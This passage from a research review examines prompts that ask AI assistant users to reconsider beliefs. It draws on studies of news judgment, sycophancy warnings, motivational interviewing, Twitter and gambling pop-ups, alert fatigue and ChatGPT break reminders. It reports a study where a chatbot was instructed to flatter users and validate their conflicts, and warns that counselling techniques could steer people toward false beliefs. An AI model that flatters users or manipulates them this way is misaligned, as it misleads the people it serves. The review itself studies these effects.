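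Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. In these conversations, people corrected 81.1% of their wrong first answers and abandoned 1.3% of their right ones. At those rates, discussing every item would help as long as more than about 1.6% of first answers were wrong.

These rates are far better than we should expect from an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that their system misjudged, and the AI reassured people who were already right. If the AI were instead wrong about one item in ten, and people followed it just as readily when it was wrong, the correction rate would fall to about 73% and the loss rate would rise to about 9%. Discussing every item would then help only if people had been wrong more than 11% of the time. It is plausible that people would follow a wrong AI this readily, since Shaw and Nave's participants usually adopted the assistant's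 wrong answers.

The help did not make people better at judging news on their own. Their accuracy on new items straight after the AI conversations was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and the decline was almost entirely in spotting fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, a change that was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI or were tired after using it. Because no group judged the news without AI for the whole month, the study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. Some participants nonetheless became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them to recognise false information.

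In the transcripts, people whom the AI asked how confident they were tended to do worse on fake items afterwards (a correlation of −0.42), while people who received guiding questions tended to do better (0.29). Rani and colleagues examined many such associations, so some would appear by chance. The AI may have asked about confidence more often when someone was struggling. The results are a reason to test confidence prompts carefully, but not to reject them.

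### A warning above the chat

A simpler option is to warn people about sycophancy once and leave the warning on the screen. This isn't a reassessment prompt, but testing it can show whether awareness of the problem is enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

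One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, similar to the reminders some laws require. A third saw a banner with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table shows the difference between each banner and no label in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

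| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Apparently, people could accept that the chatbot might flatter them and still hold the opinion it had flattered.

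The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The intervals for both sycophancy warnings extend beyond that for feeling in the right, so a small but useful effect remains possible. The same is true of the plain sycophancy warning's effect on willingness to repair. The warning that mentioned harms was the only one that clearly failed to increase that willingness by a meaningful amount.

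Real people may not use each reply to work out how far to trust the chatbot, as the ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' simulations does. They can't tell from a general warning whether the reply they just read was flattery, and they may assume that flattery works only on others. People who were warned also still felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, which may be how it influenced them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the chatbot's behaviour instead, for example by having it interview users about the conflict before it takes their side, but they did not test this.

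## Trials of motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which people state their own reasons for changing instead of hearing the counsellor's. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Like reassessment prompts, it has to invite people to think again without making them defend what they already think.

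### How the method works

In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) recount that addiction treatment in the US was often confrontational in the 1980s, and that clinicians regularly described people with drinking problems as in denial. When Miller listened to such people, he found them open and well aware of the harm from their drinking. He came to think that confrontation caused much of the denial.

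Miller and Rollnick's explanation is that most people who need to change a habit are ambivalent and already see reasons for and against changing it. If a counsellor argues for the change, the client tends to reply "Yes, but" and argue against it. People also tend to believe what they hear themselves say, so arguing back can strengthen the view the counsellor hoped to weaken. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to put someone right the "righting reflex", and tell counsellors to resist it. In their training exercise, perhaps one person in 20 finds it helpful when a partner lists reasons to change, while most feel annoyed, defensive, uncomfortable or powerless. This is the trainers' impression, not the result of a trial.

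Counsellors instead rely on four skills. *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide from SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, explains them in detail. The last column shows how an assistant might use them with the tenant who suspects her electricity meter.

| Skill | What the counsellor does | Possible wording for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Asks something that a yes or no can't answer | "What first made you suspect the meter?" |
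| Affirmation | Names a specific strength or effort | "You kept the old bill, so you can compare the two." |
| Reflection | Offers a best guess at what the person means or feels | "You're worried about paying for electricity you didn't use." |
| Summary | Gathers several things the person has said and asks what is missing | "You've mentioned the size of the bill, the engineer and your neighbour. Have I left anything out?" |

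Counsellors should follow each open question with two or three reflections, because a string of questions can feel like an interrogation. They listen for "change talk" (statements in favour of the change) and reflect it more than "sustain talk" (statements against it). A client hears a reason for change when she gives it, when the counsellor reflects it, and again in the summary.

When a chatbot uses these skills, people may think it agrees with them. According to SAMHSA, reflection lets a counsellor be supportive without agreeing, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took an AI's neutral replies as approval. The summary in the table repeats three weak reasons for blaming the meter, and the tenant might well take it as an endorsement.

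In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks permission and finds out what the client already knows before giving information. She then offers the information neutrally, in small amounts, and asks what the client makes of it. *Motivational interviewing* (Rollnick, Butler and colleagues, 2010) contrasts two ways of talking to an overweight patient with early diabetes. One doctor tells the patient to eat less and exercise more. The other also says that losing weight and exercising would help, but asks what feels right to the patient and leaves the decision to them. The second doctor still gives a medical opinion, so the method allows for telling people things they may not want to hear.

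Counsellors also use a scale from 0 to 10. UNC School of Medicine (2025) suggests asking clients how confident they are that they can make a particular change, and then why they did not choose a slightly lower number. *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* gives an example in which a client rates the importance of quitting drinking at 6 on a similar scale. When asked "Why not a 3?", the client says that drinking causes more problems than it used to, but when asked "Why not a 9?", the client says that they aren't ready to quit.

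Copying the first question into a reassessment prompt could have the opposite of the intended effect. Reasons for a high number on the counsellor's scale are reasons to change, but a prompt's scale measures how sure the user is of a belief, so reasons for a high number there are reasons to keep it. If the assistant asks the tenant why she said 90% and not 60%, she will probably bring up the engineer and the neighbour again, whereas asking why she didn't say 100% would invite her doubts.

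### What the comparison groups received

In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) count more than 2,000 controlled clinical trials involving motivational interviewing. Most of the trials in the main reviews measure behaviour, and the results depend heavily on what the comparison group received.

*The efficacy of motivational interviewing* (2003), a meta-analysis of controlled trials, found that adaptations of the method outperformed no treatment or a placebo by 0.25 to 0.57 standard deviations for problems with alcohol, drugs, and diet and exercise. They worked as well as other active treatments, but the results did not support using them for smoking or behaviour that risks HIV infection. *A Metaanalysis of Motivational Interviewing*, by Lundahl, Burke and colleagues, combined 119 studies and found small but statistically significant and lasting benefits over weak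 comparison groups.

Conclusions about motivational interviewing for substance use became more cautious over time. *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*, a 2011 review of 59 trials with 13,342 participants, found that it outperformed no treatment by 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the intervention (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.09), with a weaker effect at later follow-ups. Schwenker and colleagues updated that review in 2023 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to Cochrane's *Review Update*, they found that the method may reduce substance use in the short term compared with no intervention, but they had moderate to no confidence in the evidence. They also found it unclear whether the method affects people's readiness to change, which is closer to a belief than the amount they drink.

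For exercise, *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* reports results separately for each comparison group. The table gives differences measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Compared with little or no intervention | Compared with a less intensive active programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total physical activity | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.76), 55 trials | 0.23 (−0.09 to 0.56), 18 trials |
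| Moderate to vigorous activity | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.65), 28 trials | 0.61 (−0.44 to 1.65), 12 trials |
| Time spent sedentary | −0.59 (−1.18 to −0.01), 13 trials | −0.65 (−1.80 to 0.51), 7 trials |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. But the intervals are wide, and two of the three estimates are at least as large as those in the middle column, so the trials do not rule out an added benefit from the method. Some of the programmes tested also combined motivational interviewing with other help.

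Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, examined 104 reviews of the method. They graded the evidence as low or very low quality for 128 of 155 comparisons. For another 11, they found moderate-quality evidence of small benefits, mostly lasting less than six months.

The comparison with other active treatments matters most for AI assistants, because the realistic alternative to a carefully worded prompt is usually a plain correction. Motivational interviewing has its clearest advantage over doing nothing, and a designer can infer little from that about whether it would work better than simply telling the tenant about the dates.

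One trial also suggests a problem with fixed schedules. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) describe a trial in which the method had almost no effect on drug use. Its manual required therapists to draw up a plan for change at the end of a single session, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of clients became more committed during the session and then abstained almost completely for a year. Among the rest, commitment fell back to zero when planning began, and they went on using drugs, though about half as often as before. Researchers found this split only afterwards, and the second group might have done worse under any manual. Miller and Rollnick also cite a meta-analysis in which the method had twice the effect in studies without a manual. Both findings favour prompts that respond to what the user has just said.

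### Vaccine hesitancy

Vaccine trials come closer to measuring beliefs, because hesitancy often includes beliefs about whether a vaccine is safe or necessary. Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023), in *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, report a randomised trial in south-eastern France in which midwives' interviews with mothers after birth reduced the mothers' hesitancy. *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* describes the method as highly effective and discusses similar sessions that Gagneur and colleagues ran in maternity wards in Quebec. *Mobile Health–Based Motivational Interviewing to Promote SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination in Rural Adults*, the plan for a pilot trial, states that the method is effective in raising vaccination rates among children and adolescents, but that its effect on hesitancy among underserved rural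 adults is unknown.

Hesitancy can fall without beliefs becoming more accurate. A mother might become less hesitant because she has learned something true about a vaccine or because she likes and trusts the midwife, and either would count as a success.

The sessions also aim to move people towards a particular choice. *The Effects of Motivational Interviewing on Promoting Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* describes a pilot trial with South Asian mothers and daughters, in which one-hour sessions aimed to resolve ambivalence about the vaccine and draw out talk about change. That goal is reasonable because strong evidence supports the vaccine. But like the conspiracy experiments, a trial that counts only movement towards vaccination can't measure the loss rate. If a parent had a sound medical reason to delay her child's vaccination, such a trial would count her continued reluctance as a failure.

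### Chatbots that use the method

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot for smokers that researchers developed with clinicians experienced in motivational interviewing and tested on 106 people. A week after the conversation, participants' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's utterances were consistent with the method, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants gave the chatbot good ratings for empathy, but lower ones than human counsellors typically receive.

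The rise in confidence is a before-and-after comparison of the same people, so it doesn't show how much of the rise the chatbot caused. Greater confidence may help a smoker to quit, and counsellors have good reason to encourage it, but it can also worsen calibration. If confidence rises by 1.7 points and the chance of quitting hardly changes, a smoker who was already overconfident becomes more so.

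Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also tried motivational interviewing on vaccine hesitancy, in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*. They used a randomised trial, which better isolates a chatbot's effect. The trial examined attitudes to vaccines, and a change in attitude would not by itself show that people had become better informed.

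Checking whether a chatbot follows the method is a separate problem. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people find the method difficult to learn and need continuing supervision to keep to it. It also points to evaluations that use experts' ratings instead of the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, a formal scoring system. Miller and Rollnick report almost no correlation between how good clinicians thought they were at the method and how well they performed in recorded practice.

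Even a perfect score would show only that a chatbot had the right manner. It could still ask open questions, reflect every answer and respect the user's choices while helping them build a case for something false.

### Rewriting a blunt prompt

Suppose the tenant is about to send her letter refusing to pay, and the assistant displays this prompt: "You may be wrong about your meter. Are you sure? You should check the dates on your bills."

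An assistant using the style of motivational interviewing might say, "You don't want to pay for electricity you didn't use, and you kept the old bill, so you can compare the two. May I point out something about the dates? Whether to send the letter is up to you." If she agrees, the assistant continues, "The new bill covers 61 days and the old one covers 30. What do you make of that?"

| Blunt wording | New wording | Reason for the change |
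|---|---|---|
| "You may be wrong about your meter." | "You don't want to pay for electricity you didn't use" | Reflects her aim, which a correct answer would serve. Contradicting her belief invites a defence, and repeating it could sound like agreement. |
| No equivalent | "you kept the old bill, so you can compare the two" | Affirms something specific and true. Praising her reasoning would be flattery, because she has overlooked the dates. |
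| "You should check the dates on your bills." | "May I point out something about the dates?" | Asks permission instead of giving an order. |
| No equivalent | "Whether to send the letter is up to you." | Acknowledges her freedom to choose, which Miller and Rollnick say often makes people less defensive. |
| "Are you sure?" | "What do you make of that?" | Asks an open question, and only after giving her the fact she needs to answer it. |

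The new version also includes the number of days each bill covers, which is missing from the blunt one. Because facts mattered so much in the debunking experiments, this addition could easily be more useful than the courtesy. A fair test of the style would put the same two numbers in both prompts.

### Whether the method can improve beliefs

Miller and Rollnick distinguish motivational interviewing from therapies that replace faulty beliefs, and sum up the counsellor's attitude as "You have what you need, and together we'll find it." This attitude suits a smoker who already knows that smoking is dangerous, but not a user who is missing a fact. It suits the tenant only because the dates are in bills she has already seen.

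Arguing may do more harm when people are torn about a habit whose dangers they know than when they are mistaken about something they have never checked. This may explain why the debunking experiments worked even when the researchers presented the chat as a debate, which would not have happened if the righting reflex always backfired.

Behaviour can also improve while beliefs stay the same. Someone can drink less without learning anything new about alcohol, so a successful trial of motivational interviewing does not show the correction rate or the loss rate.

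A more serious concern is that the techniques could lead people toward false beliefs just as effectively as true ones. For example, a parent might correctly believe that a vaccine is safe but be only 80% sure. A skilled interviewer could ask why she isn't 100% sure, reflect each worry back to her, and then summarize them. She would hear her doubts three times and her reasons for trust perhaps not at all, and because the doubts came from her, she might feel that she had reached the conclusion on her own.

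Miller and Rollnick consider it unethical to use motivational interviewing to sell a product, and they acknowledge that practitioners have used some of its skills for their own benefit. They also maintain that it can't create motivation where a person has none. This gives beliefs only limited protection, since even people who are right usually have a few doubts that an interviewer could draw out.

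Miller and Rollnick themselves advise against using the method when the counsellor should not favour one choice. They recommend a decisional balance instead, which gives equal attention to the arguments on each side. An assistant that doesn't know whether the meter is faulty could likewise ask the tenant for the evidence for and against a fault.

Defenders of using motivational interviewing in AI assistants can reply that an assistant doesn't need the whole method. Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* divides it into a relational part of empathy and respect, and a technical part of drawing out and reinforcing change talk. An assistant could use only the relational part by asking permission, acknowledging that the user decides, and listening to the answer, without favouring any conclusion in advance.

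This reply is sound but incomplete, because trials of the full method don't show that half of it works. SAMHSA cites several studies in which clients who voiced more change talk had better outcomes. Those clients may have been more motivated from the start, but if change talk is what makes the method work, the assistant would be leaving out the effective part. What remains might still reduce reactance and so help users consider a fact they would otherwise reject, but any gain in accuracy would have to come from the fact itself.

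Asking permission also has a drawback, because a tenant who is 90% sure may say no and never learn about the dates. When a mistake could be expensive, the assistant could state the two numbers outright and ask permission only to discuss them. She would still decide what to do about the letter, but she would know the relevant fact.

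## Field studies of interruptions in other settings

A user who receives a reassessment prompt is usually busy with something else, unlike a counsellor's client, who has come to talk about a problem. Social media companies, gambling sites, hospitals and software makers have interrupted busy people for years, sometimes in very large experiments. Unlike most laboratory studies, this research can show how many people respond while pursuing their own goals, and whether they keep responding after repeated messages. Its main gap is that nearly all of it measures clicks, posts or money, so it provides neither a correction rate nor a loss rate.

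### Reconsidering an offensive reply

In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a triggered prompt on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. When users tried to send English-language replies, an algorithm scored the replies for threats, harassment and personal attacks. If a reply scored high enough, half of the users saw a prompt that showed them the reply again and let them send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

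The group with prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts apparently didn't discourage people from taking part. That side effect would be very hard to check for in a laboratory study.

Users sent 69% of the flagged replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. When the researchers read 100 of the revisions, they judged 37 to be less offensive than the original and three to be more offensive. Many of the rest disguised a swear word with asterisks or made no real change. Counting cancellations and less offensive revisions, about one prompt in six had the intended effect immediately. The algorithm that flagged replies also counted the offensive ones for the main result, so it may have missed disguised swearing and slightly inflated the 6.4% figure.

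The prompts also affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, but the counts support 12.9%.) However, people responded less to each new prompt, cancelling 11% of replies at the first one and a smaller share after that. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design over time to counter this habituation. They also suggest a more favourable explanation, that users had begun to think before pressing the button, so the replies that still triggered a prompt were ones they meant to send.

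The detector that triggered this prompt was unusually good. Human raters agreed that 95% of a sample of 1,929 flagged replies were toxic. An assistant will struggle to detect false beliefs as reliably, because an insult is visible in the text, while the truth of a belief often depends on facts that nobody has mentioned.

### Opening an article before sharing it

In June 2020, Twitter began testing a prompt for users who were about to share an article they hadn't opened. According to The Star's *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it* (2020), Twitter planned to extend the prompt worldwide after the trial. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* quotes Twitter's own results, which showed that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt and that the number opening an article before sharing it rose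 by 33%. Some people decided not to share the article after opening it.

Twitter's announcement gave no sample size or starting rate, so the results are hard to interpret. A 40% increase could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%. People may also open an article without reading it. Still, the prompt sent people to new information, which the theory favours over asking them to search their own minds. Twitter also planned to make the prompt smaller once a user had seen it, assuming people would remember the point.

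### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt gets people to think about whether news is true before they decide what to share. In an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), 856 Facebook and Twitter users said how likely they would be to share headlines about the pandemic. Some had first rated the accuracy of one headline on another subject. Their sharing discernment, the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones, was nearly three times that of the other participants.

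Other researchers doubted that the effect was so large. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment in 2021 and found no significant effect among their first 701 participants. After increasing the sample to 1,583, they found a small but significant effect.

The original researchers' larger body of evidence suggests that the effect is real, but its apparent size depends on the measure. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that accuracy prompts increased sharing discernment by 72% across 20 experiments. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) reports a fall of about 10% in people's willingness to share false headlines. The two figures are compatible. Suppose people would share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If a prompt cuts sharing of false headlines by a tenth, to 27%, discernment (the gap between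 the two rates) grows from four points to seven, an increase of 75%.

The effect was larger among older people, those who paid more attention to the survey, and those more inclined to reflect. It did not depend significantly on how much people said they valued accuracy. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* leaves open whether the prompts work on the few users who share very large amounts of misinformation, since those users may not take part in surveys.

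Survey experiments on accuracy prompts asked people what they would share, which may not match what they actually share. In a field experiment published in 2021, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had previously shared links from two unreliable right-wing sites. Each message asked the user to rate the accuracy of one headline. Over the next 24 hours, recipients shared news from somewhat more trustworthy sources. This is good evidence that the prompts can work outside a survey, but one day is a short time to test whether the effect lasts, and the study didn't test what would happen if people received a message every week.

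Accuracy prompts are also an imperfect model for reassessment prompts, because they seem to work by making what people share more consistent with what they already believe. The tenant who suspects her electricity meter, by contrast, needs to change her belief.

### Gambling messages that appear on a schedule

Gambling messages interrupt absorbed players at set points, and some target false beliefs, such as the idea that a long losing run makes a win more likely. New Zealand was the first country to require them on electronic gambling machines, where they must appear at irregular intervals, at least once every 30 minutes of continuous play. Chatbot break reminders have a similar design.

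Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined the results of 18 papers. They found an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations on what they call cognitive measures (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.7) and 0.51 on behaviour, such as the amount bet or the number of games played (roughly 0.3 to 0.7).

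The first figure covers cognitive measures that include false beliefs about gambling, but also whether players remembered the message, how absorbed they felt and how much they enjoyed the game. A message could score well because players remembered it, so the figure does not estimate how far the messages corrected beliefs. Results varied widely between studies. Most studies took place in laboratories, and only two followed up with participants, for no more than two weeks.

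Messages about a player's own conduct, such as a notice that they had reached a spending limit they had set, had some of the largest effects. The messages that had no effect tended to be general, like "No matter how you play, you cannot influence the outcome of the game". Similarly, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, a fixed list of facts had much less effect than arguments tailored to the person.

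### A large effect on one session in a hundred

The most informative gambling data come from a real website for German speakers, which showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The original message read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared this message with an enhanced one. The enhanced message added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise as a session goes on, and that taking a break often helps.

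| Comparison | Message at 1,000 games | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Sessions that stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | None | 4,220 | 5 (0.1%) |
| Earlier study | Simple | 4,205 | 45 (1.1%) |
| 2015 study | Simple | 11,232 | 75 (0.7%) |
| 2015 study | Enhanced | 11,878 | 169 (1.4%) |

The simple message made players about nine times as likely to stop at that point, and the enhanced message doubled that rate. Almost 99 in 100 players still carried on. By Auer and Griffiths' figures, the website had to show the enhanced message about 130 times to end one more session than the simple message would have. At that rate, even a small interruption cost *k* could outweigh the benefit.

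In their meta-analysis, Bjørseth and colleagues list the earlier study among those with effects above one standard deviation, which researchers would normally call very large. The effect appears so large because the calculation for yes-or-no outcomes uses the ratio of the odds, and a change from 0.1% to 1.1% produces a large ratio. Claims that a reassessment prompt has a "large effect" should also be checked against the underlying percentages, because the effect may involve very few users.

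Both comparisons were between sessions before and after a change to the website, without randomisation, so something else could have changed at the same time. Still, only the message plausibly explains the jump in the number of sessions ending at exactly 1,000 games. The enhanced message combined several ingredients, and nobody can tell which of them worked. Auer and Griffiths also didn't measure whether players' beliefs about their chances had become more accurate.

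Other field evidence is weaker still. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) reports two large field experiments in which no message significantly reduced how much people gambled. *The effects of pop up harm minimisation messages* describes a survey of gamblers in New Zealand, where the messages had been compulsory for five years. Only 57% were aware of the messages, and of those who had seen them, half read them and a quarter thought they helped to control spending. People who said the messages were likely to make them stop spent less, but they may have been more careful gamblers anyway. According to Scoop's *Pop-up messages and harmful gambling habits*, the messages were not linked to less time spent gambling.

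A 2024 review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, calls the evidence on general messages mixed. It describes one study in which critical and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling, and another in which warnings helped people who were winning but not people who were losing. If losing players are the most attached to the idea that their luck must turn, prompts on a fixed schedule will often reach people when they are least willing to listen. *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages* (Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues, 2025) also reports limited evidence that such messages improve beliefs or behaviour.

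### Giving players facts or asking them about themselves

Designers of gambling messages, like designers of reassessment prompts, choose between giving people facts and asking them about their own conduct. An informative message can state that every gambling game is partly chance, while a self-appraisal message can ask players whether they have spent more than they intended.

Monaghan and Blaszczynski, in *Impact of Mode of Display and Message Content of Responsible Gambling Signs*, compared two kinds of message on a simulated gambling machine, with 127 student gamblers in a laboratory and 124 regular players in a gambling venue. Self-appraisal messages had more effect on the thoughts and behaviour players reported, both during the session and in later gambling. Because these were players' own reports, the self-appraisal questions may only have been easier to remember.

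Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, used data from players' accounts on gambling websites as well as players' own reports. Participants came to a French hospital and gambled on their favourite site with their own money. Four times during the session, they saw an informative message, a self-appraisal question or a blank box. The analysis covered 58 people who bet on sports or horses or played poker.

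Players remembered the questions better. In the self-appraisal group, 77% correctly recalled a message, compared with 35% in the informative group. But neither group differed significantly from the blank-box group in money, time or false beliefs at the end of the session.

After 15 days, among players at risk of a gambling problem, the illusion of control (the belief that one can influence chance events) had fallen by 1.9 points in the informative group and risen by 2.7 in the blank group. Self-appraisal questions did not have this effect. Among sports and horse bettors, the questions were associated with less time spent gambling, but also with higher expectations of what gambling would bring. The questions were more memorable, but the facts did more to correct one false belief.

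That would fit the theory, but the evidence is fragile. The informative group had only 16 members, and Caillon and colleagues tested five kinds of false belief at two points in time, as well as craving and behaviour. With so many comparisons, one or two could reach significance by chance.

The messages also disturbed 53.6% of participants in the two groups that received them, and 68.7% of those at risk, by their own account. Several compared the messages to pop-up advertisements. Most still thought such messages could protect gamblers, but 83% said the messages had little or no effect on their own play. People may support prompts in principle mainly because they think other people need them.

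### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors when an order might be dangerous, for example because the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug. These prompts are triggered by a specific order and shown to experts, and mistakes can have serious consequences, yet doctors override most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites earlier research that found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that at two large medical centres, the share of drug allergy alerts that doctors overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

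A high override rate can reflect irrelevant alerts rather than careless doctors. If 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90 could be right every time. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* identifies a lack of clinical relevance and poor content as common reasons for overriding, and links low acceptance to repeated inappropriate alerts.

Overriding a bad alert is sensible, but it can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss those that could have prevented harm. Fatigue can also spread from one type of alert to another. An assistant that repeatedly questioned trivial beliefs could likewise lead a user to dismiss a well-founded question about the dose of a medicine.

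This weakens the earlier calculation that prompting is worthwhile even with an imperfect detector, because that result depends on users continuing to respond to correct flags. If they start to ignore all flags, the prompts interrupt them for almost no benefit.

Researchers attribute alert fatigue to overload, in which doctors receive more information than they have time to process, and to habituation to repeated alerts. Overload would be a reason to show fewer prompts when a user is busy, while habituation would be a reason to avoid repeating the same prompt, even when the user has plenty of time.

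### Whether a new appearance restores attention

Research on computer security warnings measures habituation more directly. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues examined whether behaviour follows the same course in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and reviewed three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to delete their photos, record them at any time, sell their browsing data or charge their credit cards. The students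 had passed a quiz on this list and could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

For one group, the warning always looked the same. For the other, its appearance kept changing, with 16 variations, half of them animated.

| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

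The students knew which permissions were risky and had reason to care, so ignorance can't explain the decline. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is few compared with the number of messages in a long conversation with an assistant. Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline. A day or more without warnings also made people more likely to reject a risky app, but they recovered only partially. Vance and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment that used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day week.

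This is one of the more useful findings for designers, because an assistant can easily reword every prompt. But even the changing warning lost 11 percentage points in three weeks, and nobody knows where it would have been after a year. The students also only had to notice a forbidden item on a list. Fresh wording might make the tenant read a question about her bill without making her think about the answer.

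### Health prompts over three weeks

Phone apps that encourage exercise send short messages during daily life, and researchers can measure the response with a wearable sensor. *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)* reports a pilot study that analysed each week separately. Among 17 participants, heart rate 30 minutes after a message was not significantly above baseline in the first week, was higher in the second, and again showed no significant difference in the third. Step counts an hour after a message, from 18 participants, followed a similar pattern.

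The study offers only weak evidence for the apparent habituation. An effect that wears off should be strongest at the start, but the first week showed no clear effect. The second-week heart rate result (p = 0.03) appears to come from a one-sided test and would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test. With so few participants, the rise and fall could easily be due to chance. The study is more useful as an example of analysing a prompt's effect week by week, because an average over all three weeks would have hidden any change.

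### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Suppose an assistant shows a prompt to every user who is about to send a letter of complaint, and 5% fewer letters go out. Some users may have found a mistake. Others may have had a sound complaint but lost their nerve, or meant to return to the letter and forgotten. The tenant might check the dates, realise that her meter is fine, and send a politer letter asking why the bill covered two months. Researchers who only counted letters would conclude that the prompt had failed in her case.

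The same problem affects the largest studies. A Twitter user who softens an insult may think no better of the person at the other end, and a gambler who stops after 1,000 games may still believe that a win was due. Companies have good reasons to count such actions, which matter in themselves and are easy to record. It is also fairly clear that less gambling and less abuse are improvements. But whether a change in belief is an improvement depends on whether the belief is true, which a platform's logs don't record.

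A field experiment could collect this data. The company would choose claims that independent experts had checked, some true and some false, and find users who had discussed them. It would randomly assign some of these users to receive prompts, then ask all of them a week later how likely they thought each claim was to be true. Many users would ignore the question, and those who answered might be unusually careful. But on a service with hundreds of millions of users, even a response from one user in 20 could give usable estimates of the correction rate and the loss rate among people who answer.

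## Reminders in deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies already interrupt long conversations, and New York and California now require some of them to do so. Most of these interruptions are about how long users have been chatting or whether they are talking to a machine, and few are about beliefs they have formed.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a pop-up during long sessions. In the version pictured in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI told users they had been chatting for a while and asked, "is this a good time for a break?" Users could click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI did not specify how long a session had to be, and it said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared, so they may be different now.

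The announcement gave no measurements, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any by December 2026. The closest comparison is the gambling website that asked players after 1,000 games whether they wanted to continue. About one session in a hundred ended at that point.

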